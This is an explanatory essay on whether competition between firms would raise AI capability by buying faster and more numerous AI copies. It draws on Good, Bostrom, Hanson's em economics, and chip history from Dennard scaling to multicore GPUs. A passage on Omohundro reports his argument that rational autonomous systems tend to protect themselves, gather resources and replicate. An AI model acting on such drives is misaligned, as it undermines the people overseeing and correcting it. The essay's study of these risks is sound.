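# Economic competition and the growth of AI through speed and parallel copies

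## The claim and the terms it needs

A recurring forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) holds that competition for profit would by itself make AI systems more capable. Firms would run their systems faster and in greater numbers to keep up with rivals, and together these purchases would lead to more capable AI, even if nobody had set out to produce it. The forecast belongs to a literature on the growth of machine intelligence that began in the 1960s. It attributes that growth to a market, while much of the literature attributes it to a machine that redesigns itself.

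The forecast needs three premises, and any of them can fail while the others hold:

- The demand premise: rivals pay for more machine cognition. Each firm expects to gain by moving faster than the others, or to lose by moving more slowly, and "competitive pressure" is the name for that expected gain or loss.
- The hardware premise: chips turn the money into serial speed, which is how fast one running system works through a chain of steps that depend on each other, and into parallel copies, which are instances of the same or similar systems that work at the same time.
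- The capability premise: speed and copies add up to greater capability, so that the whole can do things that one system at the old speed could not.

Customers may find the present systems good enough and spend their money elsewhere. Chips may stop getting faster, or a lack of electricity may leave new ones idle. A firm may run ten thousand copies of a program that answers customers' letters, and so answer ten thousand letters at once, without owning anything that could write a better letter. Over time, though, the premises depend on each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes a future in which each generation of faster chips accomplishes little more than the last, so that Intel, the chip maker, has too little incentive to build new factories. In that future the capability premise fails, and demand fails as a result.

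### What "without deliberate intent" means

Suppose two firms sell machine translation, and each needs an hour to translate a long contract. One rents more chips, cuts the wait to half an hour and wins customers from the other. The other then rents more chips too, and the customers drift back. Each firm ends with the market share it began with, but together they run twice the hardware. "Without deliberate intent" means only that neither firm intended this combined increase, though each chose to rent its own extra chips.

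The claim allows that some people want more capable AI, and the leading developers openly say they do. This makes the claim hard to test on them, because a gain in capability at such a firm may come from its own plans or from pressure from rivals, and an outsider can hardly tell which. Markets whose buyers wanted something else, such as smoother video games or faster share trades, provide clearer tests.

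The claim that nobody can stop the result is much stronger than the claim that nobody intends it. Trawler owners do not intend to empty a sea, but a quota can still keep fish in it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems are imminent*, cites a newspaper article saying that a robotic arms race "seems inevitable unless nations collectively decide to avoid one". Whether nations will do so is a separate question. An agreement, a law or a shortage of chips could halt a process that nobody planned, but only evidence can show whether any of them would.

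### From Good to Omohundro

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Starting from an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100 billion pounds to the world, he valued the machine at perhaps a million times as much, though he was unsure whether that value would be positive or negative. Yet he doubted that anyone would put up more than about 100 million pounds, and thought even that might be hard to raise before the machine existed. He hoped that what people and computers achieved together might attract grants by about 1980. Good's account doesn't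 include competition between firms, so it lacks the demand premise.

Good outlined the hardware premise. He expected a computer's pulses to be about a million times faster than the brain's. He thought that speed alone would probably not be enough, because the brain does so much of its work in parallel, so he assumed an "ultraparallel" machine. He was not certain that this much parallelism was necessary, because reliable components might need fewer operations than neurons, which often fail.

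Omohundro's paper *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* (2014) starts from the military and economic pressures that drive the development of autonomous systems. His 2013 blog post, which reuses parts of the preprint, explains how the pressure works. A system that waits for a person before each new action can act no faster than the person. Where rivals compete on time, as in high-frequency trading or the last moments of an online auction, whoever takes the person out of the loop has a large advantage. The result is machine-speed operation, in which the hardware sets the pace because no step waits for a person. Omohundro thought the pressure was strongest in war. Slides on his website, Self-Aware Systems (2014), quote a 2010 report in which the US Air Force promised "significant time-domain operational advantages" over enemies who rely on human planning. He also expected arms races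 between automated businesses, because once someone has built an autonomous agent that earns money, another copy costs little, while a system that needs people is expensive to replicate.

This argument supports the demand premise and part of the hardware premise. It does not support the capability premise, because pressure towards autonomy is not the same as pressure towards intelligence. A program that trades in microseconds without human supervision is fast and autonomous, but it may not be very intelligent. Omohundro relied on the growing power of computers to connect the two, and expected very powerful autonomous systems within about a decade. He worried mainly about how they would behave, and argued that roughly rational systems tend to protect themselves, gather resources and replicate unless their designers take great care.

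### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and the capability premise depends on this distinction. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general domains, far exceeds that of any present system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter. Money spent on chips directly buys speed and more copies, but it buys quality only if speed and more copies can produce it.

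Bostrom held that speed and parallel copies can lead to better minds. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on his book, the three forms of superintelligence differ in "direct reach", meaning the tasks at which each excels, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually lead to the others. For example, a large crowd of fast but ordinary researchers might design a better mind.

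Whether a thousand fast copies of a weak reasoner can replace one strong reasoner depends on the task. Suppose a problem has twenty steps, each building on the one before, and the strong reasoner gets each step right 99% of the time while the weak one does so half the time. The strong reasoner completes the chain with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%. A single weak copy completes it with probability 0.5^20, less than one in a million, and the chance that any of a thousand independent copies succeeds is about one in a thousand. If a reliable check follows every step, however, about five hundred copies get the first step right, the check identifies a correct result, and all thousand start the second step from it. Repeating this at each step, the copies almost always finish, which is better than the strong reasoner's 82%. But if the weak reasoner has no chance of getting one of the steps right,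 neither more copies nor more speed will help.

The arithmetic overstates how well the copies perform as a group because it assumes they are independent. Copies of one system may all make the same mistake at the same step.

Running faster also differs from running more copies. The reading-group notes use the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person who ran at ten times the normal speed would find it ten times faster, while ten people searching side by side would be only a little faster than one. A group has to divide the task and spend time communicating, and it cannot deliver any single piece of work as quickly. Its one apparent advantage is variety, which a fast worker could also get by trying different approaches in turn. On this reasoning, serial speed is worth more than the same multiple of copies, though hardware limits how much speed a buyer can get.

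Speed, too, has to be measured relative to something. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) points out that if an agent and its surroundings speed up at the same rate, their interactions stay the same but happen sooner. The agent makes better decisions only if it speeds up more than its surroundings, because it then has more time to think about each decision, and many AI algorithms give better results with more computation. If the two translation firms speed up at the same rate, this may not improve either one's position against the other, whether or not customers benefit.

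Writers disagree about how much thinking matters. In *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay that shares its title with his later book, Bostrom called human brain power arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of human civilization". *Superintelligence 6* reports an objection from the writer Kevin Kelly, who says in effect that faster thought would soon have to wait for slower processes. Economists call these bottlenecks, meaning inputs or steps that limit the result however much of the others one adds. For example, a laboratory culture that takes a week to grow would still take a week if the scientist thought a hundred times faster.

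Human research offers some discouraging evidence about the value of adding more researchers. David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, notes that a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded over forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He also cites economists who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips still improved on schedule because the industry kept adding people and money. A market can therefore keep improving a technology for decades despite falling returns, as the demand premise would suggest, but only while spending keeps growing.

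AI copies may scale better than human researchers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the path from human-level AI to superintelligence, observes that identical AI systems could share what they learn at high bandwidth, including the numerical adjustments that make up their learning, while people must put their knowledge into words. This makes communication within the group easier, but it doesn't help with a step that no copy can take.

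### Terms for the systems and for measuring them

"Compute" means the number of calculations available or used, or the chips that perform them. Training is the computation that produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers until its output fits the data or earns a good score. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model, and a developer pays for it with every request. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. It usually writes them one after another, so tokens per second is a natural measure of its serial speed. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code.

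According to *From AGI to ASI*, more compute can make a model "think" in greater depth, by speeding up a sequence of calculations, or in greater breadth, by running more of them in parallel. Engineers make a similar distinction for the service as a whole between latency, the wait for one result, and throughput, the number of results per second. A bakery that goes from one oven to ten has ten times the throughput, but each loaf still takes as long to bake.

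Two measures of capability recur in the debate. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a one-hour horizon at 50% succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may need only minutes. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model, which the research institute Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks, or standard tests. Combining them helps because a single benchmark stops being informative once the best models solve nearly all of it. Both measures describe one model at a time, so a firm could double its number of copies without changing either. A rising score is therefore evidence of better models, but little evidence of what more copies can do.

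### Fast and slow trajectories

Writers on this subject call the period of rapid growth a "takeoff", but they disagree about what counts as fast. According to Thorstad, Bostrom called a takeoff "fast" only if it took minutes, hours or days, and "moderate" if it took months or years. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, calls a takeoff of months or years "slow". It cites the researcher Paul Christiano, who compares a slow takeoff to an Industrial Revolution that runs ten to a hundred times faster. CeSIA also separates speed from continuity, since growth can be very fast and still follow a smooth, predictable curve.

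Defining fast and slow AI growth by their effects avoids disputes about timing. On a fast trajectory, AI capabilities grow faster than society visibly adjusts its laws, jobs and prices. On a slow trajectory, large economic effects appear years before the growth peaks.

How long a large gain in capability takes depends heavily on the shape of the growth curve. Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold gain would take twenty years if capability doubled every two years. In a model by Bostrom where the growth rate rises over time, the first doubling takes 7.5 months, the thousandfold gain is complete before month 18, and the formula gives infinite capability at month 18. Such curves deserve suspicion. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated world population growth in this way and arrived at an infinite number of people in 2026.

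Feedback could make AI's growth accelerate. When AI earns money, investors pay for more compute, which yields more capable AI that earns more. This loop runs through the market and needs new chips, factories and power stations. In the software feedback loop, AI improves AI software, which yields AI that improves the software further, all on a fixed stock of chips. Yudkowsky compares AI feedback to a nuclear pile, where the reaction grows only if each neutron releases, on average, more than one successor. Likewise, if each improvement in AI leads to less than one further improvement of the same size, the process dies out. He distinguishes this from a mere economic speed-up, such as the one in the economist Robin Hanson's model of copied minds, which contains no agent smarter than a person.

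How far the claim holds in a given market depends on the answers to four questions. Who paid, and which rival did they fear? How much serial speed and how many parallel copies did the money buy? Did capability increase, by some measure other than the amount of hardware? And what limited the process: customers, the physics of the chips, a bottleneck elsewhere, or someone's decision to stop?

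## Robin Hanson's model economy of copied minds

The economist Robin Hanson has worked out in the most detail how competition alone would produce fast and numerous machine minds. He studies brain emulations, or "ems", which are computer models of individual human brains, detailed enough to respond as those people would. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that ems are cheap to make, that anyone with suitable hardware can copy them and run them at different speeds, and that they work in competitive markets with little regulation. He also assumes that brains remain too poorly understood for anyone to redesign an em beyond a limited set of tweaks. Firms can therefore choose which people to copy, how many copies to buy and how fast to run them, but they can't buy a new kind of mind.

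### Copying and wages

Hanson set out the argument about copying in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), where he called ems "uploads". His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and is neutral about having more lawyers like herself around. When someone offers to pay for a copy of her, she accepts if the copy's wages would give it a life worth living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can instead borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. She keeps making copies until wages fall to her minimum.

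Most uploads might refuse to copy themselves, but it is enough that some are willing, as long as there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages up. Although nobody wants low wages or a crowded profession, the wage for contract lawyers then falls to nearly the lowest that any one capable upload will accept. Many other lawyers lose their jobs, even though the total number of lawyers has risen.

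In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson described the resulting wage as the sum of the cost of renting and running the hardware, the cost of training an em for the job divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. If hardware and electricity cost $1,000 a year and training an accountant costs $1 million, each of ten copies has to recover $100,000. With a million copies, that share falls to $1 and the wage ends up close to $1,000 a year. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall within about a factor of four of the hardware cost by the time a thousand scanned people compete for jobs.

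His formal model of growth doesn't need brains at all. He announced it in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998) as an analysis of "uploads or AIs". In a fuller version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the output of the economy is

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Labour includes any machine intelligent enough to take over a person's job. While such machines cost more than they earn, nobody builds them, and wages rise with output per person. Once they pay, investors keep buying them until one more machine worker earns as much as one more ordinary computer. From then on, wages fall along with the price of computers.

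Growth speeds up because factories can now make labour. Let a be the yearly growth of general technology, n the growth of the human population, and p the rate at which computer prices fall. Before machine workers appear, output grows at the rate

g = (a + αn + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

and afterwards at the rate

g = (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − α − β − γ).

Hanson uses values he considers conservative: α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, a = 1%, n = 1.5%, and computer prices that halve every two years, which makes p about 35%. The first formula gives growth of 4.3% a year and the second 45%, so output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. If customers insist on human service in jobs that keep a fifth of labour's old weight in production, output doubles every 27 months.

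Serial speed does not appear separately in these formulas, because an em that runs twice as fast counts as two workers. Hanson also says in *The Age of Em* that the speed of ems should not add much to growth. The economy grows fast mainly because factories can make workers as quickly as they make other capital.

### What speed costs

Even if speed adds little to growth, individual buyers may want it badly. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson treats speed as a good with supply and demand. Supply depends on hardware. A brain consists of billions of slow cells that all work at once, and one fast circuit can simulate many of them in turn. A buyer who wants an em to think twice as fast can therefore use twice as many circuits and give each half as many cells, at about twice the cost.

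The book's chapter *Scales* contains two estimates of the "top cheap" speed, the highest speed at which cost still rises nearly in proportion to speed. The first is based on signal speeds. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, which is between one million and 300 million times faster. The second is based on reaction times. A neuron usually needs at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest known circuits switch about 10 billion times faster. If a program could compute one neuron's firing in 10,000 circuit cycles, the em would run about a million times faster than a person. Nobody knows whether 10,000 cycles would be enough, and Hanson grants that expensive energy or cooling would lower the top cheap speed. Above the proportional range, each extra 1% of speed costs more than 1%, and the premium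 grows without limit as speed approaches a maximum of perhaps a billion times human speed.

If the yearly cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, a job costs the same at every speed. If hardware that runs an em at human speed rents for h a year, an em at s times human speed costs hs a year. A job that needs W years of the em's own experience takes W/s calendar years, so it costs hs × W/s = hW. The table shows the results for a yearly rent of $1,000 at human speed and a job of ten subjective years. Its last column gives the greatest distance at which two ems of that speed can talk without noticing a delay, scaled from Hanson's figure of 15 kilometres for ems at a thousand times human speed.

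| Speed (human = 1) | Rent per year | Time to finish | Total cost | Distance for natural talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | 10 years | $10,000 | 15,000 km |
| 1,000 | $1 million | 3.7 days | $10,000 | 15 km |
| 1,000,000 | $1 billion | 5 minutes | $10,000 | 15 m |

Now suppose that each year of delay costs the buyer an amount v. The job then costs hW + vW/s, which falls as s rises for any positive v. The buyer therefore prefers more speed, up to the top of the cheap range or some other limit.

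Memory adds to the cost of running an em slowly. Katja Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* that an em needs about the same amount of memory at any speed, so a slow one occupies it for longer per unit of work. Once memory is the main expense, slowing down saves almost nothing. Hanson used her estimates of the brain's memory and computing capacity to put the slowest worthwhile speed at about one ten-billionth of human speed, with a range from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth.

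### Who would pay for speed

Hanson lists seven influences on demand, four of which push speed up. A firm will want faster ems for a project that is racing against others, or that would otherwise take up much of the economy's doubling time. In a negotiation or argument, an em gains by out-thinking the other side, and speed matters more when the stakes are higher, so the leaders of organisations run faster than their subordinates. Coordination also favours speed, because one fast em can do two closely linked jobs that would otherwise need two ems in constant discussion. The single em may suit one of the jobs less well and loses time switching between them, but Hanson thinks the trade-off is often worthwhile in design and management. He imagines one very fast em writing a whole intricate software project, or filling a thousand senior posts in the same firm. Lastly, an employer may run a worker's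 sleep and leisure at high speed to shorten the interruption.

Only races and negotiations involve rivalry in the strict sense, because in those cases the value of speed comes from being faster than someone else. If both sides speed up, neither gains an advantage and both still pay for the extra speed, as with the two translation firms. Hanson includes "overly fast ems" among the likely market failures in his model economy.

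The three remaining influences tie an em's speed to its surroundings. The first is physical equipment. A limb or machine has natural periods of movement, and an em controlling it gains little by reacting much faster than the shortest period. Human reaction times suit human limbs, while an em running at a thousand times human speed would suit a body about a millimetre tall. The second is conversation, which is easier between minds of similar speed. Ems that often talk to people would run near human speed, and others would run at common standard speeds, although a slow em could move to faster hardware for a meeting with its boss.

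Fast ems also have to be close together to talk without noticeable delay. A person who reacts in a tenth of a second doesn't notice a shorter delay. For an em running at a thousand times human speed, the same threshold is a tenth of a millisecond. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, enough for a question and an answer between two ems 15 kilometres apart. At a million times human speed, the limit is 15 metres.

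For these reasons Hanson expects ems' speeds to cluster, with each cluster about eight times faster than the one below. He expects most ems to run at about a thousand times human speed, give or take a factor of four. An em slightly faster than its colleagues would gain a little time but could no longer talk with them easily.

Because the cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed, it is still hard to see why most ems would run so far below the top speed. A firm could replace 256 workers at human speed with 16 workers at sixteen times human speed and get the same work done in the same time, for the same computing cost and a sixteenth of the memory. Hanson's factors give the firm two reasons not to do this. Sixteen workers would match 256 different jobs less well, and faster workers have to sit closer together, in the crowded centres of the em cities. Both reasons limit speed, but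 neither explains why the typical speed would be a thousand times human speed in particular, and that figure depends heavily on the size of the cities. According to the chapter *Variations*, typical speeds may decline slowly during the em era, because a growing economy builds larger cities that signals take longer to cross. In this model, competition raises speed early on, and later growth may gradually lower it while the number of ems keeps rising.

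### An economy that doubles in a month

Hanson's growth model has output doubling every 18 months, but in the book he chooses a doubling time of one month. The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague and critic of Hanson, quotes his two reasons for this figure in a review on Econlib. One is how fast factories could copy themselves. Some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took as long to make, a printer could reproduce in a week, and if it took ten times as long, in about five weeks. Hanson concludes that present manufacturing could replicate itself in a few weeks to a few months.

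Hanson also argues from history. Growth jumped when farming replaced foraging, and again when industry replaced farming. If the next jump is of similar size, the economy would double every week to every month. Hanson calls this a weak clue, and the result depends heavily on which past jump is used. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he gives a doubling time of about 900 years for most of the past seven thousand years. The doubling time is now 16 years, about 56 times shorter. Another jump of that size would shorten it to three and a half months, which is outside his range.

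Caplan replies that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow such growth, among them zoning rules, natural resources and any essential task that ems do badly and people must do instead. He would be amazed if an em economy even doubled the world's annual growth rate. Hanson answers in *Caplan on Age of Em* that one could have used the same argument to rule out the earlier jumps. Obstacles delayed farming and industry until people overcame them, and people would have a strong motive to do so again if it might let one city or nation dominate the world. He adds in *Caplan Debate Status* that growth rates have twice risen more than fiftyfold, each time in less time than the economy had previously taken to double.

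Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that monthly doubling would require overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks. Even if ems arrive, he considers a one-in-a-million chance of monthly doubling generous. An economy that doubles monthly grows about four-thousandfold in a year, so a permit that takes a year to obtain would arrive twelve doublings late. At today's pace, the economy completes only a sixteenth of a doubling in that time. Hanson's historical evidence shows that growth can jump, but not that every supply and every approval can keep up with monthly doubling.

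In another Econlib post, Caplan also claims that the world economy will never double even in a year, but newer calculations count against this. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder used American data on what each industry buys from the others to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce itself with present technology. He found a doubling time of about a year, after allowing for construction delays and resource depletion, and about two years if people consume part of the output. *The Industrial Explosion*, from the research institute Forethought, likewise estimates that fully autonomous robot factories could replicate about once a year with current physical technology. Both calculations assume that machines do all the work, which Caplan's bottlenecks would prevent. If machines did do all the work, a doubling time of a year would be much easier to defend than one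 of a month.

### Who wants so many ems?

Bill Woolsey, a reader of Caplan's posts, questioned the demand premise by asking what the ems would produce, and why. Hanson replied in the comments that the em economy is a subsistence economy, which mostly produces what its members need: computers, energy, cooling, structures and communication. His reply doesn't explain who wants what the economy produces.

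Woolsey pressed the point a few days later in a comment on Caplan's rejoinder, arguing that free software gives nobody a reason to build hardware for it. People build hardware for some purpose and then run as many programs as the purpose needs, so Woolsey asked why anyone would want an economy that exists mainly to house more ems. Hanson's 1994 paper already contained a possible answer based on selection. Uploads that spend their income on new copies that earn a good return, rather than on comforts, end up with most of the wealth and make up most of the population after many rounds of copying, even if they began as a small minority. The demand for more ems then comes from these uploads.

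The answer works only if ems can keep what they earn, or if lenders and owners reinvest it for them. Caplan expects ems to be neither free nor ambitious, because he thinks their makers would copy the most robot-like people and treat them as slaves. That would make at least 90% of the book's details wrong. Hanson says in *My Questions For Bryan* that fast population growth would put pressure on wages, and delays would affect fast minds, however robot-like ems are. He seems right about both. An owner who has to pay for an em's hardware faces the same cost whether or not the em is free, and the speed of light limits communication between obedient ems too. But enslaved ems would not choose to multiply, so the demand for copies would have to come from people.

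### The cost of faster chips

A processor uses more energy per calculation when its clock runs faster, which challenges Hanson's assumption that cost rises in proportion to speed. The assumption can still hold if a buyer can gain speed by adding circuits at the same clock rate. But neurons constantly exchange signals, and the circuits simulating them would have to do the same. Spreading a brain over more circuits gives each one less to calculate, so it spends a larger share of its time waiting for signals. Under Amdahl's law, a general form of this limit, the steps that cannot be divided among circuits cap the speed gained by adding more.

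Suppose the rent rises with the square of speed, so that an em at speed s costs hs² a year. A job of W subjective years takes W/s years, so its rent comes to hWs, which rises in proportion to speed. If each year of delay costs the buyer v, the total cost is hWs + vW/s, which is lowest at s = √(v/h). A buyer who loses a hundred times the human-speed rent h for every year of delay would therefore choose only ten times human speed. If rent rose only in proportion to speed, the same buyer would choose the fastest speed in the cheap range.

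Hanson's supply curve already steepens at high speeds, so the disagreement is about the speed at which this happens, and nobody can settle it without knowing how to simulate a brain. The argument about copying holds either way, because a second em needs a second set of chips, not faster chips. If speed is expensive, competition will shift more spending to copies.

### Copied people and trained models

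Hanson expected ems to come before human-level AI software. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, he said experienced AI researchers typically reported that their fields had come 5 to 10% of the way to human abilities in twenty years, a pace that implied another two to four centuries. Since then, trained models have come into wide commercial use, but nobody has emulated a human brain. The book's detailed predictions about em cities and bosses may therefore describe a world that will never exist.

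The economics of copying carries over more easily. A developer trains a model once and runs many copies, and Hanson had already compared the training of uploads to the economics of software in 1994. His wage formula also fits, including its last term, because the price can stay far above the cost of the hardware if only one developer has a model that can do a job, and it falls when a second developer has one.

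An em, however, starts with all the abilities of the person it copies, so copying a good lawyer adds to the supply of good lawyers. Copying an AI model adds to that supply only if the model can do a lawyer's work. The relation between cost and speed also has to be worked out separately for language models, because they write tokens in sequence and their price per unit of speed may not follow the em's.

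The largest difference is in what the model assumes about capability. Hanson treats the design of the mind as fixed, so his economy multiplies the best human workers without producing a better mind than theirs. He was sceptical that even cheap em researchers would greatly speed up research on other kinds of AI. In another post on Overcoming Bias, he argues that much of the em economy's growth would come from making more ems. If this accounted for half of the growth, ten steps of innovation would accompany twenty steps of growth. A developer of trained models can spend the income from today's copies on training a better model. This option doesn't exist in Hanson's economy, so we can't use his model to predict whether competition would lead firms to take it.

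## Graphics chips and the end of faster clocks

We can test the claim against the history of computer chips, which most buyers wanted for purposes other than AI. Until the early 2000s, chip makers competed to sell ever faster processors for ordinary computers. Then heat kept them from making processors much faster, so they began to put several on one chip. Makers of graphics chips had already gone much further in that direction because video game players wanted better pictures. Researchers later found that these chips suited neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting many internal numbers.

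### Dennard scaling

A processor works in steps, and its clock sets the number of steps per second. A clock rate of one gigahertz (GHz) means a billion steps per second. Clocks could speed up for decades because transistors, the switches that make up a chip, became faster and used less energy as they shrank.

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out the rule now known as Dennard scaling. If an engineer divides all of a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor κ, the circuit switches κ times faster, and κ² times as many transistors fit in the same area. The team built transistors at two sizes, a factor of five apart, and the small ones behaved almost exactly as predicted.

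The heat from each square millimetre depends on the number of switching circuits there, the electric charge each has to move (its capacitance), the clock rate and the square of the voltage. The National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012) multiplies the changes together:

power density = κ² × (1/κ) × κ × (1/κ)² = 1

With the usual scaling factor κ of 1.4, each generation of chips had twice as many transistors and ran 1.4 times faster, but was no harder to cool because its power density stayed the same.

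Chip makers raised clock rates even faster than this by also cutting the work done in each step. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), the length of a step fell from 60–90 times the delay of a basic circuit in the late 1980s to 12–25 times in 2003–2004. Single-processor performance grew by more than 50% a year for 16 years. The council says chip makers pushed for faster clocks partly because they were competing with each other and partly because doubling the number of transistors alone made a processor only about 50% faster.

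The programmer Herb Sutter saw the same pressure from the customer's side. *The Free Lunch Is Over* (Sutter, 2004) describes how designers let processors run instructions out of order to save time, even though this could change what a program did.

This extra speed used a lot of energy. With transistor improvements factored out, Intel's Pentium 4 was about six times faster than its older i486 but drew 23 times the power. Across Intel's designs, power use rose in proportion to performance raised to an exponent of 1.73. That is closer to 2 than to the exponent of 1 that Hanson assumed for ems, at least for processors that gain speed in this way.

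### Why the clocks stopped

Dennard's rule had a flaw that he and his colleagues pointed out in 1974. A transistor lets a little current through even when it is off, and this leakage does not shrink with the transistor. It grows about tenfold for every 0.1 volts that engineers lower the threshold, the voltage at which the transistor switches on. While thresholds were around 0.8 volts, the leakage was too small to matter. By the generation of chips with 90-nanometre features, in the mid-2000s, it had become a noticeable part of a chip's power use, and engineers could no longer lower the voltage much.

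If the voltage stays fixed, the last factor in the formula becomes 1, and power density grows by a factor of κ², roughly doubling with each generation. But air cooling can remove only about 130 watts from a processor.

Intel reached 2 GHz in August 2001. Sutter calculated that, on the earlier trend, it should have reached 10 GHz by early 2005, but in 2004 it was selling chips at 3.4 GHz. Semiconductor Digest (2004) reported that on 7 May 2004 Intel dropped two processors, code-named Tejas and Jayhawk, to concentrate on chips with two processors, or "cores". That autumn it also gave up its plans for a 4 GHz chip. Intel's president, Paul Otellini, told reporters that the company would otherwise have hit a "power wall". CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion* quotes him as saying, "You just can't ship desktop processors at 150 W."

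Multiple cores offered a way around the power limit because slower cores do more work per unit of energy. Suppose a chip can use a fixed amount of power, and power use is proportional to performance raised to the exponent 1.73, as in Intel's designs. Two cores sharing that power can each run at 67% of the speed of a single core, so together they do 34% more work. Four cores can each run at 45% and together do about 80% more. But a program that can use only one core runs slower than it would on the single-core chip.

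Researchers had argued for such chips since the mid-1990s, but they attracted little attention while single processors were improving quickly. In 2005, according to Kube-Dojo's *The Multicore Wall*, Intel and its rival AMD shipped their first dual-core desktop chips, and Sun shipped a server chip with eight cores. According to doc.surf's *Tejas and Jayhawk*, a single-core Pentium 4 at 2.8 GHz was rated at 84 watts, and a dual-core Pentium D at the same clock rate was rated at 95 watts, only 11 more. Clock rates have risen slowly since then. Intel's fastest desktop processor of 2024 peaked at 6.2 GHz, well short of the 10 GHz once expected in 2005.

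Chipmakers competed just as hard after clock speeds stalled. Otellini said AMD's success with server chips was one reason Intel was speeding up its plans. Competition sustained investment in chips, but physical limits meant that this investment produced more cores and little extra serial speed.

### What more processors can do

Extra cores help only with work that can be split up. Gene Amdahl, an engineer at IBM, argued in 1967 that this was a severe limit. In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, he complained that "prophets" had been announcing for over a decade that the single computer had reached its limits.

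Amdahl's law follows from simple arithmetic. Let a job take one hour on one processor, and let p be the share of that hour spent on work that divides evenly among processors. With n processors, this part takes p/n hours. The rest still takes 1 − p hours, however many processors there are, so the job speeds up by a factor of

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If 95% of a job that takes one hour on a single processor can be divided among many, 20 processors give a speedup of about 10. With 1,000 processors, the job takes 0.05 + 0.00095 = 0.05095 hours, a speedup of about 19.6. The speedup can't exceed 20, however many processors are added.

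Amdahl thought that about 40% of the instructions in real programs had to run in sequence. According to HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015), he expected programmers to halve this share but probably never cut it to a third, and concluded that parallel computers would speed programs up by a factor of five to seven at most.

In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988), John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States disputed the assumption that the problem stays the same size. He argued that people who get a bigger computer rarely use it to run the same job. A weather forecaster with more processors may divide the map into smaller squares and still wait an hour for the forecast. The parallel part of the job grows, while the serial part, such as loading the program, may stay much the same.

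Suppose the larger job takes one hour on n processors, and they spend a share p of that hour on parallel work. A single processor would need (1 − p) + pn hours, so the speedup is (1 − p) + pn. The table compares the two formulas for p = 0.95.

| Processors | Speedup on a fixed job (Amdahl) | Speedup on a job that grows (Gustafson) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 950 |

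The formulas are consistent because Amdahl measured p on one processor and Gustafson measured it on many. The enlarged job in the last row is about 99.995% parallel when measured Amdahl's way.

In *Development of Parallel Methods for a 1024-Processor Hypercube*, Gustafson, Montry and Benner tested both cases on three scientific problems, involving waves, fluids and the strength of structures. On problems of fixed size, 1,024 processors were 502 to 637 times as fast as one. When the problem grew with the machine, they were 1,009 to 1,020 times as fast. Amdahl's formula still held, but under it the fixed-size results imply that only 0.06 to 0.1% of the work in these problems was serial, far below his estimate of 40%.

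The difference matters a good deal for the hardware premise. More processors give Gustafson's forecaster a better forecast in the same time, but Amdahl's law still limits the speedup for a buyer who needs one particular answer faster than a rival.

### Games pay for parallel chips

Drawing an image is one of the easiest tasks to do in parallel. A 1,920 by 1,080 screen has about two million pixels, so a game that redraws it 60 times a second has to compute about 124 million colours a second. Most of these need the same few calculations and don't depend on one another. A graphics processing unit (GPU) therefore has many simple arithmetic units that work side by side, while an ordinary processor has a few complex cores.

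Makers such as Nvidia and ATI competed for players who wanted more detail and smoother movement. Nvidia's GeForce 256, from 1999, coloured dots in four parallel channels at 0.12 GHz. The GeForce 8800 GTX of 2006 had 128 arithmetic units at 1.35 GHz, and the GTX 580 of 2010 had 512 at 1.54 GHz. Between 2006 and 2010, the number of units quadrupled while the clock rate rose by 14%. (Nvidia calls these units "cores", but each does far less than a core of a Pentium.)

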